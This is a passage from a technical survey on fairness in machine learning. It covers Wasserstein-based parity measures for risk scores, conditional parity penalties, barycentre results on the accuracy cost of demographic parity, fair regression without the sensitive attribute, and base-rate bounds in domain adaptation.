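Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, warn that a company could deliberately lower the W1 distance between groups by stretching the parts of the score scale where the groups are similar and shrinking the parts where they differ. The distance can also change without any intent to manipulate it. A logistic regression can report either a probability or the weighted sum behind it, and the two versions have different W1 values even though they rank everyone identically.

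Becker and colleagues' solution is to choose thresholds from the population instead of from the scale. Pick a person at random, select everyone who scores higher, and measure the gap between the groups' selection rates. The average gap is

$$R = \int \big| P(S_0 > s) - P(S_1 > s) \big| \, f(s) \, ds ,$$

where $f$ is the density of scores in the whole population. Becker and colleagues prove that $R$ equals W1 after each score has been replaced by its rank in the population, as a number between 0 and 1. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves $R$ unchanged. In the example, $R$ is 0.5 under both labellings, which is its value whenever two groups' scores don't overlap.

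Ranks also give a guarantee about the largest gap that does not depend on how tightly the original scores are clustered. If the larger group makes up a share $w$ of the population, the density of its ranks is at most $1/w$, so for continuous scores the largest gap is at most $\sqrt{2R/w}$. With two equal groups and $R = 0.02$, this limit is about 28 percentage points.

However, ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. That is reasonable when the score only decides who gets a loan. If it also sets the interest rate, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 matters more than the difference between 0.49 and 0.51, and W1 on the original scale is more informative. Becker and colleagues propose $R$ for auditing and do not train models with it.

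### Error rates and calibration

A distance of zero does not show whether the right people receive high scores. Suppose half the members of each of two groups would repay, and a model gives half of each group a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. In the first group, the high scores go to exactly the people who would repay, while in the second they go to people at random. The distributions are identical, so W1 is zero, and at a threshold of 0.5 the lender selects half of each group. But the true-positive rate is 100 per cent in the first group and 50 per cent in the second, and the false-positive rates are zero and 50 per cent.

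One reply is to match score distributions within each true label. The proof of the threshold identity applies unchanged to each subset. Becker and colleagues show that W1 among people who would repay equals the gap in true-positive rates averaged over thresholds, and W1 among those who would default equals the average gap in false-positive rates. When both distances are zero, equalised odds holds at every threshold. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) treats all these criteria as one family that differ only in the subset of people they compare.

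In credit scoring, *findr* (2026) offers a W1 penalty for each of demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, reach a similar result for decisions instead of scores. They measure the W1 distance between the joint distribution of decision and group and the one expected if the two were independent. This distance is proportional to a weighted sum of the demographic parity gaps, or of the equal-opportunity gaps if it is computed within each true label.

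The choice of thresholds matters here too. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult census data to predict high income. With thresholds spread evenly over the scale, the gap between men and women averaged 0.161 in true-positive rates and 0.118 in false-positive rates. With thresholds drawn from the population's scores, the averages were 0.107 and 0.164, so the false-positive gap became the larger one. The second method gives low thresholds more weight because most people in these data have low scores.

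Within-label matching requires enough people with each label in every group. The labels must also be accurate, and equally accurate in every group. In lending, the labels are incomplete because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Calibration is a separate requirement from equal output distributions. A score is calibrated within a group if, among members who score $s$, a fraction $s$ have a positive label. In the example of the perfect and random classifications, a score of 0.8 means certain repayment in one group and a 50 per cent chance in the other. A loan officer who knows this has a reason to treat the same score differently in each group.

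Calibration and strong demographic parity cannot both hold when base rates differ. The mean of a calibrated score equals the group's base rate, so if 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would repay, the mean scores must be 0.8 and 0.6. W1 is at least the gap in means, so a penalty that pushes W1 below 0.2 leaves the scores miscalibrated for at least one group.

Matching output distributions within each label does not restore calibration. If the groups have the same base rates as before, and both have a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, about 97 per cent of approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 92 per cent in the second.

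COMPAS, a score US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, shows the opposite pattern. Becker and colleagues reversed the score so that higher values were favourable. Among people who did not reoffend, the share above the threshold was on average 16 percentage points lower for African-American than for white defendants. The calibration gap was 3 points and was not statistically significant.

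Calibration alone is weak protection, though. A lender could give every member of a group the group's average score, which is calibrated but hides any differences between reliable and unreliable borrowers. Becker and colleagues also note that ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without any constraint, especially when the inputs reveal group membership.

### Parity within income levels

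Zero distance can also hide differences between similar applicants. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give this hypothetical loan process:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
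| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The lender approves half of the applicants of each sex, so demographic parity holds. But at every income level, women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than men's. The overall rates are equal only because the women who apply tend to have higher incomes. If applicants with the same income are equally qualified, the process discriminates against women.

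Conditional demographic parity requires equal output distributions across groups within each level, or stratum, of a chosen feature such as income. A model that uses income alone satisfies it automatically but predicts poorly. Training a separate model for each stratum leaves little data for each model. Ghassemi and colleagues instead propose two penalties for a single model trained on everyone.

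FairLeap measures W1 between the groups within each stratum and takes a weighted average:

$$\sum_l q_l \, W_1(P_{0,l}, P_{1,l}) .$$

In the loan table, W1 for the yes-or-no decisions is 0.2 at every income level, so this penalty is 0.2 where an ordinary parity penalty would be zero. The weights $q_l$ matter when the gap differs between levels. Suppose women outnumber men ten to one, incomes are distributed as in the table, and there is a 20-point gap only at low incomes. Weighting each level by its share of all applicants gives a penalty of 0.03, although 60 per cent of men have low incomes. Weighting each level by the average of the men's and women's shares gives 0.07. Ghassemi and colleagues offer both options, as well as equal weights for all levels.

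FairBiT uses one nested transport problem. An inner problem finds the cost of matching one group's scores at income level $l$ with the other group's scores at level $l'$. An outer problem then matches the two income distributions:

$$\min_\gamma \sum_{l,l'} \gamma(l,l') \Big[ W_2^2(P_{0,l}, P_{1,l'}) + C\,|l-l'|^2 \Big].$$

The constant $C$ is added whenever a plan pairs people at different income levels. Ghassemi and colleagues set it high enough that pairing people within a level always adds less to the total. They argue that the penalty then measures exactly the gaps between groups within each level, but this also requires both groups to have the same income distribution. In the loan table, any plan must pair at least half of the men with women at another income level. FairBiT then also moves the scores of those pairs closer together, which conditional parity does not require.

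Ghassemi and colleagues tested both penalties on four datasets with small neural networks, averaging ten runs per setting. On every dataset, both methods achieved some of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and the gaps within strata when they measured those gaps by each method's own distance.

On Adult, where the strata were occupations, FairBiT had a modest advantage over ordinary matching. The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Without a penalty, the AUC was 0.83 and the gap within occupations, on FairBiT's measure, was 0.080. At one setting, FairBiT kept the AUC at 0.83 and reduced the gap to 0.041. An ordinary Wasserstein penalty, which didn't use occupation, gave an AUC of 0.82 and a gap of 0.045. The gaps varied between runs by more than 0.01, so these results don't show which method is better.

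The baseline may also be too low, since another method in the comparison had an AUC of 0.88 with its correction set to zero, which left the data unchanged. A model that used only occupation had no gap, but its AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance. The ordinary penalty did best on overall demographic parity, and the conditional penalties often improved it little.

Conditional penalties don't need outcome labels, but they do need several people from each group in every stratum. A continuous feature such as income has to be divided into bands, and each added feature multiplies the number of strata. Ten income bands and nine education levels give 90 strata, or 180 combinations with two groups. A sample of 5,000 then has an average of about 28 people per combination, and a minibatch has far fewer. Somebody must also decide which features are legitimate to condition on. Conditioning on occupation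 treats pay differences between occupations as acceptable, even if discrimination affected who entered them.

### Whether demographic parity is the right aim

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, acknowledges that any choice of fairness criterion can be disputed. Much of the dispute over demographic parity is about whether to trust the recorded labels.

The argument for demographic parity is that it doesn't use labels. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model that perfectly reproduces a biased history will satisfy fairness criteria based on labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers parity especially relevant in employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable labels are hard to obtain. For the same reason, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic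 Parity Constraints* (2026) adopts parity for combining the judgements of annotators who may be biased.

Parity is also used in legal assessment. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a check equivalent to statistical parity when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation. However, checking for a gap between groups is a weaker requirement than training a model to remove it.

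Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit agency SCHUFA, object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They consider parity an unintuitive measure of fairness in most cases and argue that a large disparity should prompt an investigation of its causes, since some disparities have legitimate explanations. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues also consider equal decisions unsuitable in some cases where the sensitive attribute affects the decision.

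Suppose a lender's records show that 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women repaid. If 70 per cent of women actually repaid but biased record-keeping marked some of them as defaulters, a model that reproduces the records satisfies equalised odds as measured on those records, yet it rejects 20 of every 70 women who would repay. A check for demographic parity would reveal this. If the records are correct, selecting 60 per cent of each group to achieve demographic parity means rejecting men who would repay and lending to women who would default, which can harm the women as well as the lender.

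The data are identical in both worlds, so no calculation on them can settle which criterion is appropriate. That depends on how the labels were produced. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) recommends parity where labels are hard to trust and equal opportunity where they are reasonably accurate, but it lists criminal justice under both headings, so the field of application is a poor guide. Missed payments, which a bank's computer records the same way for everyone, are a better basis for equalised odds than a manager's past promotion decisions. But even accurate repayment records can reflect earlier wage discrimination, and whether a lender should compensate for that is a moral question.

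Parity also doesn't correct the labels. In the world with biased records, the lender could raise women's selection rate from 50 to 70 per cent to match the men's. For every 100 women, it would then select 20 more from the 50 marked as defaulters. Of those 50, 20 would actually repay. If the model cannot tell these 20 from the other 30, it will on average select 8 who would repay and 12 who would default.

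## What the proofs say parity costs in accuracy

Matching the distributions of two groups' predictions usually makes the predictions less accurate. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently prove an exact formula for the smallest possible increase in squared error. The most accurate predictor with strong demographic parity moves the distribution of each group's best predictions to the Wasserstein barycentre of those distributions. The added error is the weighted sum of the squared W2 distances between the groups' distributions and the barycentre.

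### The barycentre theorem

Let $f^*(x,s)$ be the average outcome among people in group $s$ with features $x$. No predictor has a lower squared error than $f^*$. Let $\nu_s$ be the distribution of these best predictions in group $s$, and $p_s$ the group's share of the population. For predictors $g$ that satisfy strong demographic parity,

$$\min_{g} \; \mathbb E\big[(Y-g)^2\big] - \mathbb E\big[(Y-f^*)^2\big] = \min_{\nu} \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu).$$

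The proof has four steps.

1. The noise around $f^*$ averages zero for every combination of features and group. The error of $g$ is therefore the error of $f^*$ plus the average squared difference between $g$ and $f^*$.
2. Under parity, $g$ has the same distribution $\nu$ in every group. Within group $s$, replacing $f^*$ with $g$ amounts to a transport plan from $\nu_s$ to $\nu$, which costs at least $W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$.
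3. The added error is therefore at least the weighted sum of these distances, which is smallest when $\nu$ is the barycentre.
4. Matching equal ranks achieves this minimum:

$$g^*(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, F_{s'}^{-1}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

Each person's fair prediction depends on their rank within their own group. It is the average of the predictions at that rank in every group, weighted by the groups' shares.

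Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of candidates, and the predicted market salary is 40,000 at the minority's median and 50,000 at the majority's. The formula gives both median candidates 48,000, so the minority candidate gains 8,000 and the majority candidate loses 2,000. An employer who hires one of each pays 6,000 more in total. An employer who hires in proportion to the population pays the same total, because four majority candidates each lose 2,000 for every minority candidate who gains 8,000.

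The theorem assumes that the predictor can be any function of the features and the sensitive attribute. It also assumes that the outcomes have finite variance and that each group's best predictions have a density, so that ties have probability zero. If many people share one prediction, the best plan may have to give them different predictions, which can require randomisation. The outcome may be yes or no, in which case $f^*$ is a probability.

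If the best predictions for two groups of equal size follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, the barycentre of those distributions is normal with variance 1 and mean 1. Matching it moves every prediction by 1, so full parity adds 1 to the squared error. If outcomes vary around the best predictions with a variance of 4, the total error rises from 4 to 5. Predicting 1 for everyone would also satisfy parity, but it would add 2 to the error because it also discards the differences within each group.

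For two groups, the added error simplifies to $p_1p_2W_2^2(\nu_1,\nu_2)$. If the group with mean 0 made up only 20 per cent of the population, the barycentre's mean would be 1.6 and parity would add 0.64 to the error. The average added error is lower, but predictions for the smaller group now move by 1.6 and those for everyone else by 0.4.

Parity can increase error even when the groups' mean best predictions are equal. If two groups of equal size have best predictions with mean 0 but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the barycentre has a standard deviation of 2, and parity adds 1 to the mean squared error. With yes-or-no outcomes, each group's mean best prediction is its base rate, so parity always increases error when base rates differ.

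### Partial parity

Closing half the gap adds much less than half the squared error that closing all of it would. In the example with means 0 and 2, moving them to 0.5 and 1.5 shifts each prediction by 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the squared error, while moving both to 1 adds 1.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove that this kind of partial move is the best one available. They measure a predictor's unfairness $\mathcal U(f)$ as the weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups' predictions to their barycentre. For $f^*$, this equals the cost of full parity. Suppose a lender will accept a fraction $\alpha$ of the original unfairness. The most accurate predictor within that limit is

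$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\, f^* + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\, g^*, \qquad \text{added error} = (1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\, \mathcal U(f^*).$$

Each prediction moves the same fraction of the way from its original value to its fully fair one. The square roots appear because $\alpha$ applies to squared distances. For the two normal groups, the path looks like this:

| Gap closed | Group means | Unfairness left ($\alpha$) | Added squared error |
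|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 29% | 0.29 and 1.71 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

A claim that a method "halves unfairness" is therefore ambiguous. On the squared scale, halving unfairness closes only 29 per cent of the gap between the groups, with about 9 per cent of the accuracy loss that closing the whole gap would cause. Closing the last tenth of the gap accounts for 19 per cent of that total loss.

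The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that, for any predictor, the square root of its added error plus the square root of its remaining unfairness is at least $\sqrt{\mathcal U(f^*)}$. Predictors on the path achieve equality, so no other predictor can have both a smaller added error and less unfairness than one of them. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any estimator that reliably meets the fairness limit has an added error of at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,\mathcal U(f^*)$, however large the sample.

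The partial corrections preserve the ranking within each group and let the user choose the group weights, which need not match population shares. With population shares, a minority moves most of the way towards the majority. Equal weights move both groups equally far towards each other, and weights inversely proportional to group size move the majority towards the minority. Choosing the weights also means choosing how much each group's errors count.

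### Predicting without the sensitive attribute

The barycentre formula needs each person's group to find their rank. A lender may not know an applicant's group, or the law may forbid using it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, find the most accurate fair predictor for this case when there are two groups.

The predictor now sees only the features $x$, so the best unconstrained prediction is $\eta(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$. The optimal fair prediction depends on this number and on one other:

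$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(S=1\mid X=x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(S=2\mid X=x)}{p_2}.$$

$\Delta$ is positive if the features are more typical of group 1, negative if they are more typical of group 2, and zero if they are equally common in both. People with $\Delta=0$ contribute equally to both groups' distributions, so they keep their original predictions. For everyone else, the transport cost of moving a prediction from $\eta$ to $y$ is $(\eta-y)^2/|\Delta|$. Changing a prediction does more to close the gap between the groups when $|\Delta|$ is large, so the optimal plan moves those predictions further.

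Suppose two groups are equally large, and the plan matches a person with a prediction of 0 to one with a prediction of 2. The first person has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to group 1, which gives $\Delta=1.6$. The second has a 30 per cent chance of belonging to group 1, so $\Delta=-0.8$. Their common fair prediction is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0+1.6\times 2}{1.6+0.8}\approx 1.33.$$

The person with the more revealing features moves twice as far.

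This predictor uses an estimate of the attribute instead of the attribute itself. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. A feature with no bearing on repayment can change an applicant's score just because it helps predict the applicant's sex.

If the features never reveal group membership with certainty and $\eta$ does not already satisfy parity, every fair predictor that lacks the attribute will also give some members of the same group tied scores or reverse their order. A woman who is more likely to repay than another woman may get a lower score because her features are more typical of men. The barycentre formula never reverses the order of members of the same group. Withholding the attribute also can't reduce the smallest error possible under parity, since a predictor that has the attribute need not use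 it.

Guessing each person's group and then applying the barycentre formula as if the guess were correct can fail, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample. Two groups are equally large. Best predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A, and between 0.5 and 1 in group B. The best guess assigns everyone with a prediction below 0.5 to A and everyone above 0.5 to B.

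With the true groups, the formula spreads both groups' predictions evenly between 0.25 and 1. With guessed groups, members of A who score above 0.5 receive the correction meant for B, so 25 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B end up above 0.625. The same people were above 0.75 before the correction, so it has not narrowed the gap between the groups at this point in the ranking.

Training a model to satisfy parity between the guessed groups does not solve the problem either, as Generali Lince and colleagues show with a separate counterexample. The shortcut works when features identify the group almost perfectly. Otherwise, guessing the group discards the difference between a 51 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of membership, which $\Delta$ retains.

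### Two penalties and two kinds of partial parity

Generali Lince and colleagues extend partial parity to predictors without the attribute. They solve

$$\min_f \; \mathbb E\big[(f(X)-\eta(X))^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathcal U_D(f),$$

where $D$ is either squared W2 or total variation. The penalty $\mathcal U_D$ compares predictions only on the part of the feature distribution that the two groups do not share. For total variation, this equals the distance between the groups' full prediction distributions. For squared W2, it is at least as large as that distance, so a penalty of zero still guarantees parity.

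Both versions reduce to a single transport problem that matches people with positive $\Delta$ to people with negative $\Delta$. The penalties differ in what happens to each matched pair, whose original predictions are $h_1$ and $h_2$.

- Under the W2 penalty, the two predictions move towards each other until the remaining gap is $(h_1-h_2)/\big(1+\lambda(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)\big)$.
- Under the total-variation penalty, both people receive the same prediction if $(h_1-h_2)^2/(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)$ is at most $\lambda$. Otherwise, neither prediction changes.

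If the attribute is available, the W2 penalty gives predictors on Chzhen and Schreuder's path and closes a share $\lambda/(\lambda+p_1p_2)$ of every gap, which is less than the whole gap for any finite $\lambda$. For groups of equal size, $\lambda=0.25$ closes half of each gap and $\lambda=2.25$ closes 90 per cent.

Suppose one group has predicted salaries of 30 and 33 thousand, the other has 31 and 37 thousand, and the model takes group membership as an input. With $\lambda=0.25$, the W2 penalty moves the two lower predictions from 30 and 31 to 30.25 and 30.75, and the two higher ones from 33 and 37 to 34 and 36. With $\lambda=1$, the total-variation penalty gives the lower pair exact parity at 30.5 and leaves the higher pair at 33 and 37.

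Generali Lince and colleagues relate the W2 penalty to egalitarianism, because everyone shares in the adjustment, and the total-variation penalty to sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough rather than equal amounts. The second comparison is loose, because the total-variation penalty doesn't guarantee anyone a sufficient salary, and it leaves unchanged the pairs with the largest gaps relative to the weights.

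Partial parity has another advantage when the attribute is unavailable. Suppose the $\Delta$ values in the example, 1.6 and −0.8, were a hundred times smaller, so that the features revealed almost nothing about group membership. Exact parity would still move the matched pair to 1.33, because its formula depends only on the ratio of the two values. A W2 penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ would move the first person by about 0.016.

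In simulations by Generali Lince and colleagues, their method for exact parity greatly increased the error when group membership was almost independent of the features. There was hardly any gap to remove, but the method still pushed predictions towards the overall mean.

### Results on Law School and Communities and Crime

Generali Lince and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called FAUST, which corrects the predictions of an existing model. It uses that model's predictions and a classifier's estimates of each person's group probabilities to calculate $\Delta$. It then solves the transport problem on a sample with group labels and trains a random forest to produce corrected predictions for new people without needing their labels.

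The main experiments use two datasets. Law School has 20,649 students, about 85 per cent of them white. The task is to predict first-year grades, and the groups are white and non-white students. Communities and Crime has 1,994 US communities with 128 features. The task is to predict the violent crime rate, and the groups are communities with a white or non-white majority. The base model is a linear regression, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

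The comparison included two existing methods that also work without the attribute. FairReg learns randomised predictions on a grid of values, and FRAPPÉ trains a small neural network to add a correction. The table shows the results when each method aimed for full parity, as multiples of the uncorrected model's values:

| Method | Law School: squared error | Law School: W2 gap | Communities: squared error | Communities: W2 gap |
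|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 0.35 |
| Guess the group, then correct | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 0.23 |

FAUST removed about 90 per cent of the W2 gap on both datasets. Some of the remainder is sampling noise, because two finite samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. Guessing the group gave lower errors but left much larger gaps. On the Adult census data, where the groups were men and women, guessing left 85 per cent of the gap.

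FAUST's advantage over FairReg is clearer for fairness than for accuracy. FAUST had the lower error in the table, but in a separate comparison on Communities and Crime, it raised the linear model's squared error from 0.022 to 0.045, while FairReg raised it to 0.043. FAUST had the smaller W2 gap in both comparisons, and also with a random forest or gradient boosting as the base model.

The theorem helps explain why parity reduced accuracy so much more on one dataset than on the other. On Law School, the original $W_2$ gap was 0.028. Given the groups' shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, $p_1p_2W_2^2$ is about 0.0001, roughly 1 per cent of the original error of 0.009. On Communities and Crime, the gap was 0.310, and a quarter of its square is 0.024, which is more than the original error. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem applies to the best possible predictions and a known attribute.

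The 5 per cent increase on Law School is also a larger loss than it seems. Predicting the same grade for every student gives an error of 0.0101, and the original model's error was only about a tenth lower. Parity removed a substantial part of that advantage. On Communities and Crime, a constant prediction has an error of 0.055. The linear model reduced this to 0.022, and full parity with FAUST eliminated roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the improvement.

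For partial parity, the W2 penalty gave better trade-offs than the total-variation penalty, even when Generali Lince and colleagues measured unfairness by total variation. In theory, the total-variation penalty should do better by that measure. It probably did worse because its optimal predictions jump from "merged" to "unchanged" at a threshold, and a model trained on a finite sample will blur that jump.

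FAUST also depends on the quality of its inputs. When Generali Lince and colleagues added noise to the group probabilities, the corrections became too weak and the W2 gap grew. Noise in the original predictions mainly increased the error.

### Where the theorem stops

The formula measures squared error, which can differ greatly from the number of wrong decisions. Suppose everyone in one group has a 49 per cent chance of repaying, everyone in an equally large group has a 51 per cent chance, and a lender approves applicants at 50 per cent or above. Predicting 50 per cent for everyone adds only 0.0001 to the squared error but raises the share of wrong decisions from 49 to 50 per cent. If the chances were 60 and 90 per cent, parity would add 0.0225 to the squared error and change no decisions. Le Gouic and colleagues note that their formula does not give the excess classification error.

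Divol and Gaucher cite an earlier proof that, when the attribute is available, thresholding the optimal barycentre predictor gives the best classifier under demographic parity. The threshold reflects how bad it is to wrongly approve someone compared with wrongly rejecting them. Divol and Gaucher prove that, without the attribute, this works at every threshold only if the best fair classifiers are nested, meaning that a stricter classifier never accepts someone whom a more lenient one rejects. This condition can fail, and then at least one threshold gives a suboptimal classifier.

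Restricted models can also lose more accuracy than the formula implies. For a general class of models, Le Gouic and colleagues prove only that the excess error is at least the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances that any model in the class can achieve. The bound is exact if each group's best predictions have a density and the class contains every predictor with the same group distributions as one of its members.

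In the example with means 0 and 2, suppose the best prediction is the value of one feature. A linear model that uses this feature but not the group can achieve parity only by ignoring the feature, which adds 2 to the error. Letting the model shift each group's predictions by a separate constant reduces the added error to 1, the value in the theorem.

The theorem measures accuracy against the recorded outcome, which may be biased. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that the market salary in their example "might be discriminatory". Suppose predictions of the recorded outcome have means 0 and 2, but past discrimination made the first group's records 2 too low, so both groups have a true mean of 2. Full parity moves both means to 1 and raises the measured error by 1.

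However, parity reduces the error measured against the true outcomes. The original predictor was wrong by 2 for half the population, which added 2 to the average squared error. The fair predictor is wrong by 1 for everyone, which adds 1. Moving the first group all the way to 2 would remove this error, but it would raise the error measured against the records by 2. If the records were accurate instead, the measured increase of 1 would be the true increase. As with the choice of fairness criterion, we can't tell from the recorded data alone which case applies.

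## What the proofs say when label proportions differ

If a binary classifier's predictions have the same distribution in two populations, its error rates in those populations add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The populations can be two groups of people or two domains, so the inequality applies to both fairness and domain adaptation. Unlike the barycentre theorem, it is about wrong decisions rather than squared errors, and its bound depends only on the base rates.

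### One inequality for groups and domains

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates of the two populations, $q_0$ and $q_1$ the shares the classifier labels positive, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ its error rates. The proof has three steps.

1. A classifier that made no errors would have $q_0 = p_0$. Each error changes the number of positive predictions by one, so $|p_0 - q_0| \le R_0$. Likewise, $|p_1 - q_1| \le R_1$.
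2. By the triangle inequality, $|p_0 - p_1| \le |p_0 - q_0| + |q_0 - q_1| + |q_1 - p_1|$.
3. Combining the two gives

$$R_0 + R_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1| - |q_0 - q_1| .$$

When the predictions match exactly, $q_0 = q_1$ and the last term is zero. Otherwise, each percentage point of difference between $q_0$ and $q_1$ lowers the bound by one percentage point.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the fairness form, in which the classifier satisfies demographic parity. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would repay a loan. If a lender approves both groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 20 per cent, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 per cent or more.

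The overall error rate can hide this. Suppose the group with the lower base rate makes up 5 per cent of applicants. The lender could approve 80 per cent of each group, making no errors in the larger group and misjudging 20 per cent of the smaller one. Its overall error rate would be 1 per cent. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound therefore treats the two groups' errors equally, whatever the groups' sizes.

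The inequality sets a minimum for the total error under parity, not for how much error parity adds. A lender with poor information might already misjudge 15 per cent of each group. Those rates add up to 30 per cent, which is above the bound, so the inequality doesn't show that parity would increase this lender's errors.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, made the corresponding argument for domains. Suppose half of the catalogue photographs show kettles and half toasters, while 90 per cent of the customers' snapshots show kettles and 10 per cent toasters. A classifier with zero source error labels half of the catalogue photographs as kettles. If the feature distributions of the two domains match perfectly, it also labels half of the snapshots as kettles. But 90 per cent of the snapshots show kettles, so at least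 40 per cent of all snapshots are kettles that the classifier labels as toasters.

A classifier that labelled 70 per cent of each domain as kettles could split the unavoidable errors evenly, with an error rate of 20 per cent in each. But only the source has labels, so training pushes the source error towards zero and leaves all of the unavoidable errors in the target. Zhao and colleagues prove that using a separate feature extractor for each domain doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the predictions.

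### The upper bound that motivated matching

These results seem to conflict with the usual argument for matching, which rests on the upper bound $R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \beta$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that it holds, apart from sampling error. The discrepancy $d$ compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of classifiers in the chosen class. The term $\beta$ is $R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the best shared classifier. The proof follows a classifier $h$ from one domain to the other:

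1. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of $d$, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus $d$.
3. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives the bound. It is useful in practice because we can estimate the first two terms without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the discrepancy by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Adversarial domain classifiers are based on the same idea.

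Estimating $\beta$ would require target labels, so methods usually assume that it is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter from existing users to a new user, who receives different messages. People mostly agree about what counts as spam, so one filter could work well for everyone. If $\beta$ is large, they write, we cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training only on the source.

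Shen and colleagues prove a Wasserstein version for classifiers that output a number between 0 and 1 and whose output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs:

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + 2K\,W_1(S,T) + \beta .$$

The gap between two such classifiers' outputs changes by at most $2K$ per unit of distance. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula, the average gap can differ between the domains by at most $2K\,W_1$. Shen and colleagues assume the same labelling rule applies in both domains. They also argue that $K$ won't be too large in practice, because training usually keeps a network's weights small.

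### How matching can raise the error of the best shared classifier

The spam example uses fixed inputs. Matching changes the features the classifier uses, and $\beta$ then depends on the best classifier that uses only those features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that a feature map can never lower $\beta$. Every classifier built on the features is also a classifier of the original inputs, so the map can only reduce the set of classifiers to choose from.

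Zhao and colleagues give an example in which $\beta$ rises from its lowest possible value to 1. Each input is a single number, spread evenly over an interval:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Positive labels | above −0.5 | below 1.5 |
| Feature map | add 1 | subtract 1 |
| Features | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive labels after mapping | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

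Before the mapping, a classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is right in both domains, so $\beta$ is zero. After the mapping, the feature distributions are identical but the labels are reversed, so any label a classifier gives a feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two domains therefore add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example. The upper bound still holds, but it guarantees nothing because $\beta$ is now 1.

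Half of the labels are positive in both domains, so the base-rate inequality gives a bound of zero here. Equal class proportions are therefore not enough to make matching safe. A better feature map replaces each target input $x$ with $2 - x$, which also makes the distributions identical but puts the inputs with positive labels above 0.5. Both maps allow zero source error and zero distance, so the training objective does not favor the one that works.

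When class proportions differ, every exact match has this problem to some degree. A single classifier might label all the original catalogue photographs and snapshots correctly, making $\beta$ zero. Once the features match exactly, the base-rate inequality applies to every classifier that uses them, so $\beta$ is at least 0.4, even though the argument for matching relies on the assumption that $\beta$ is small.

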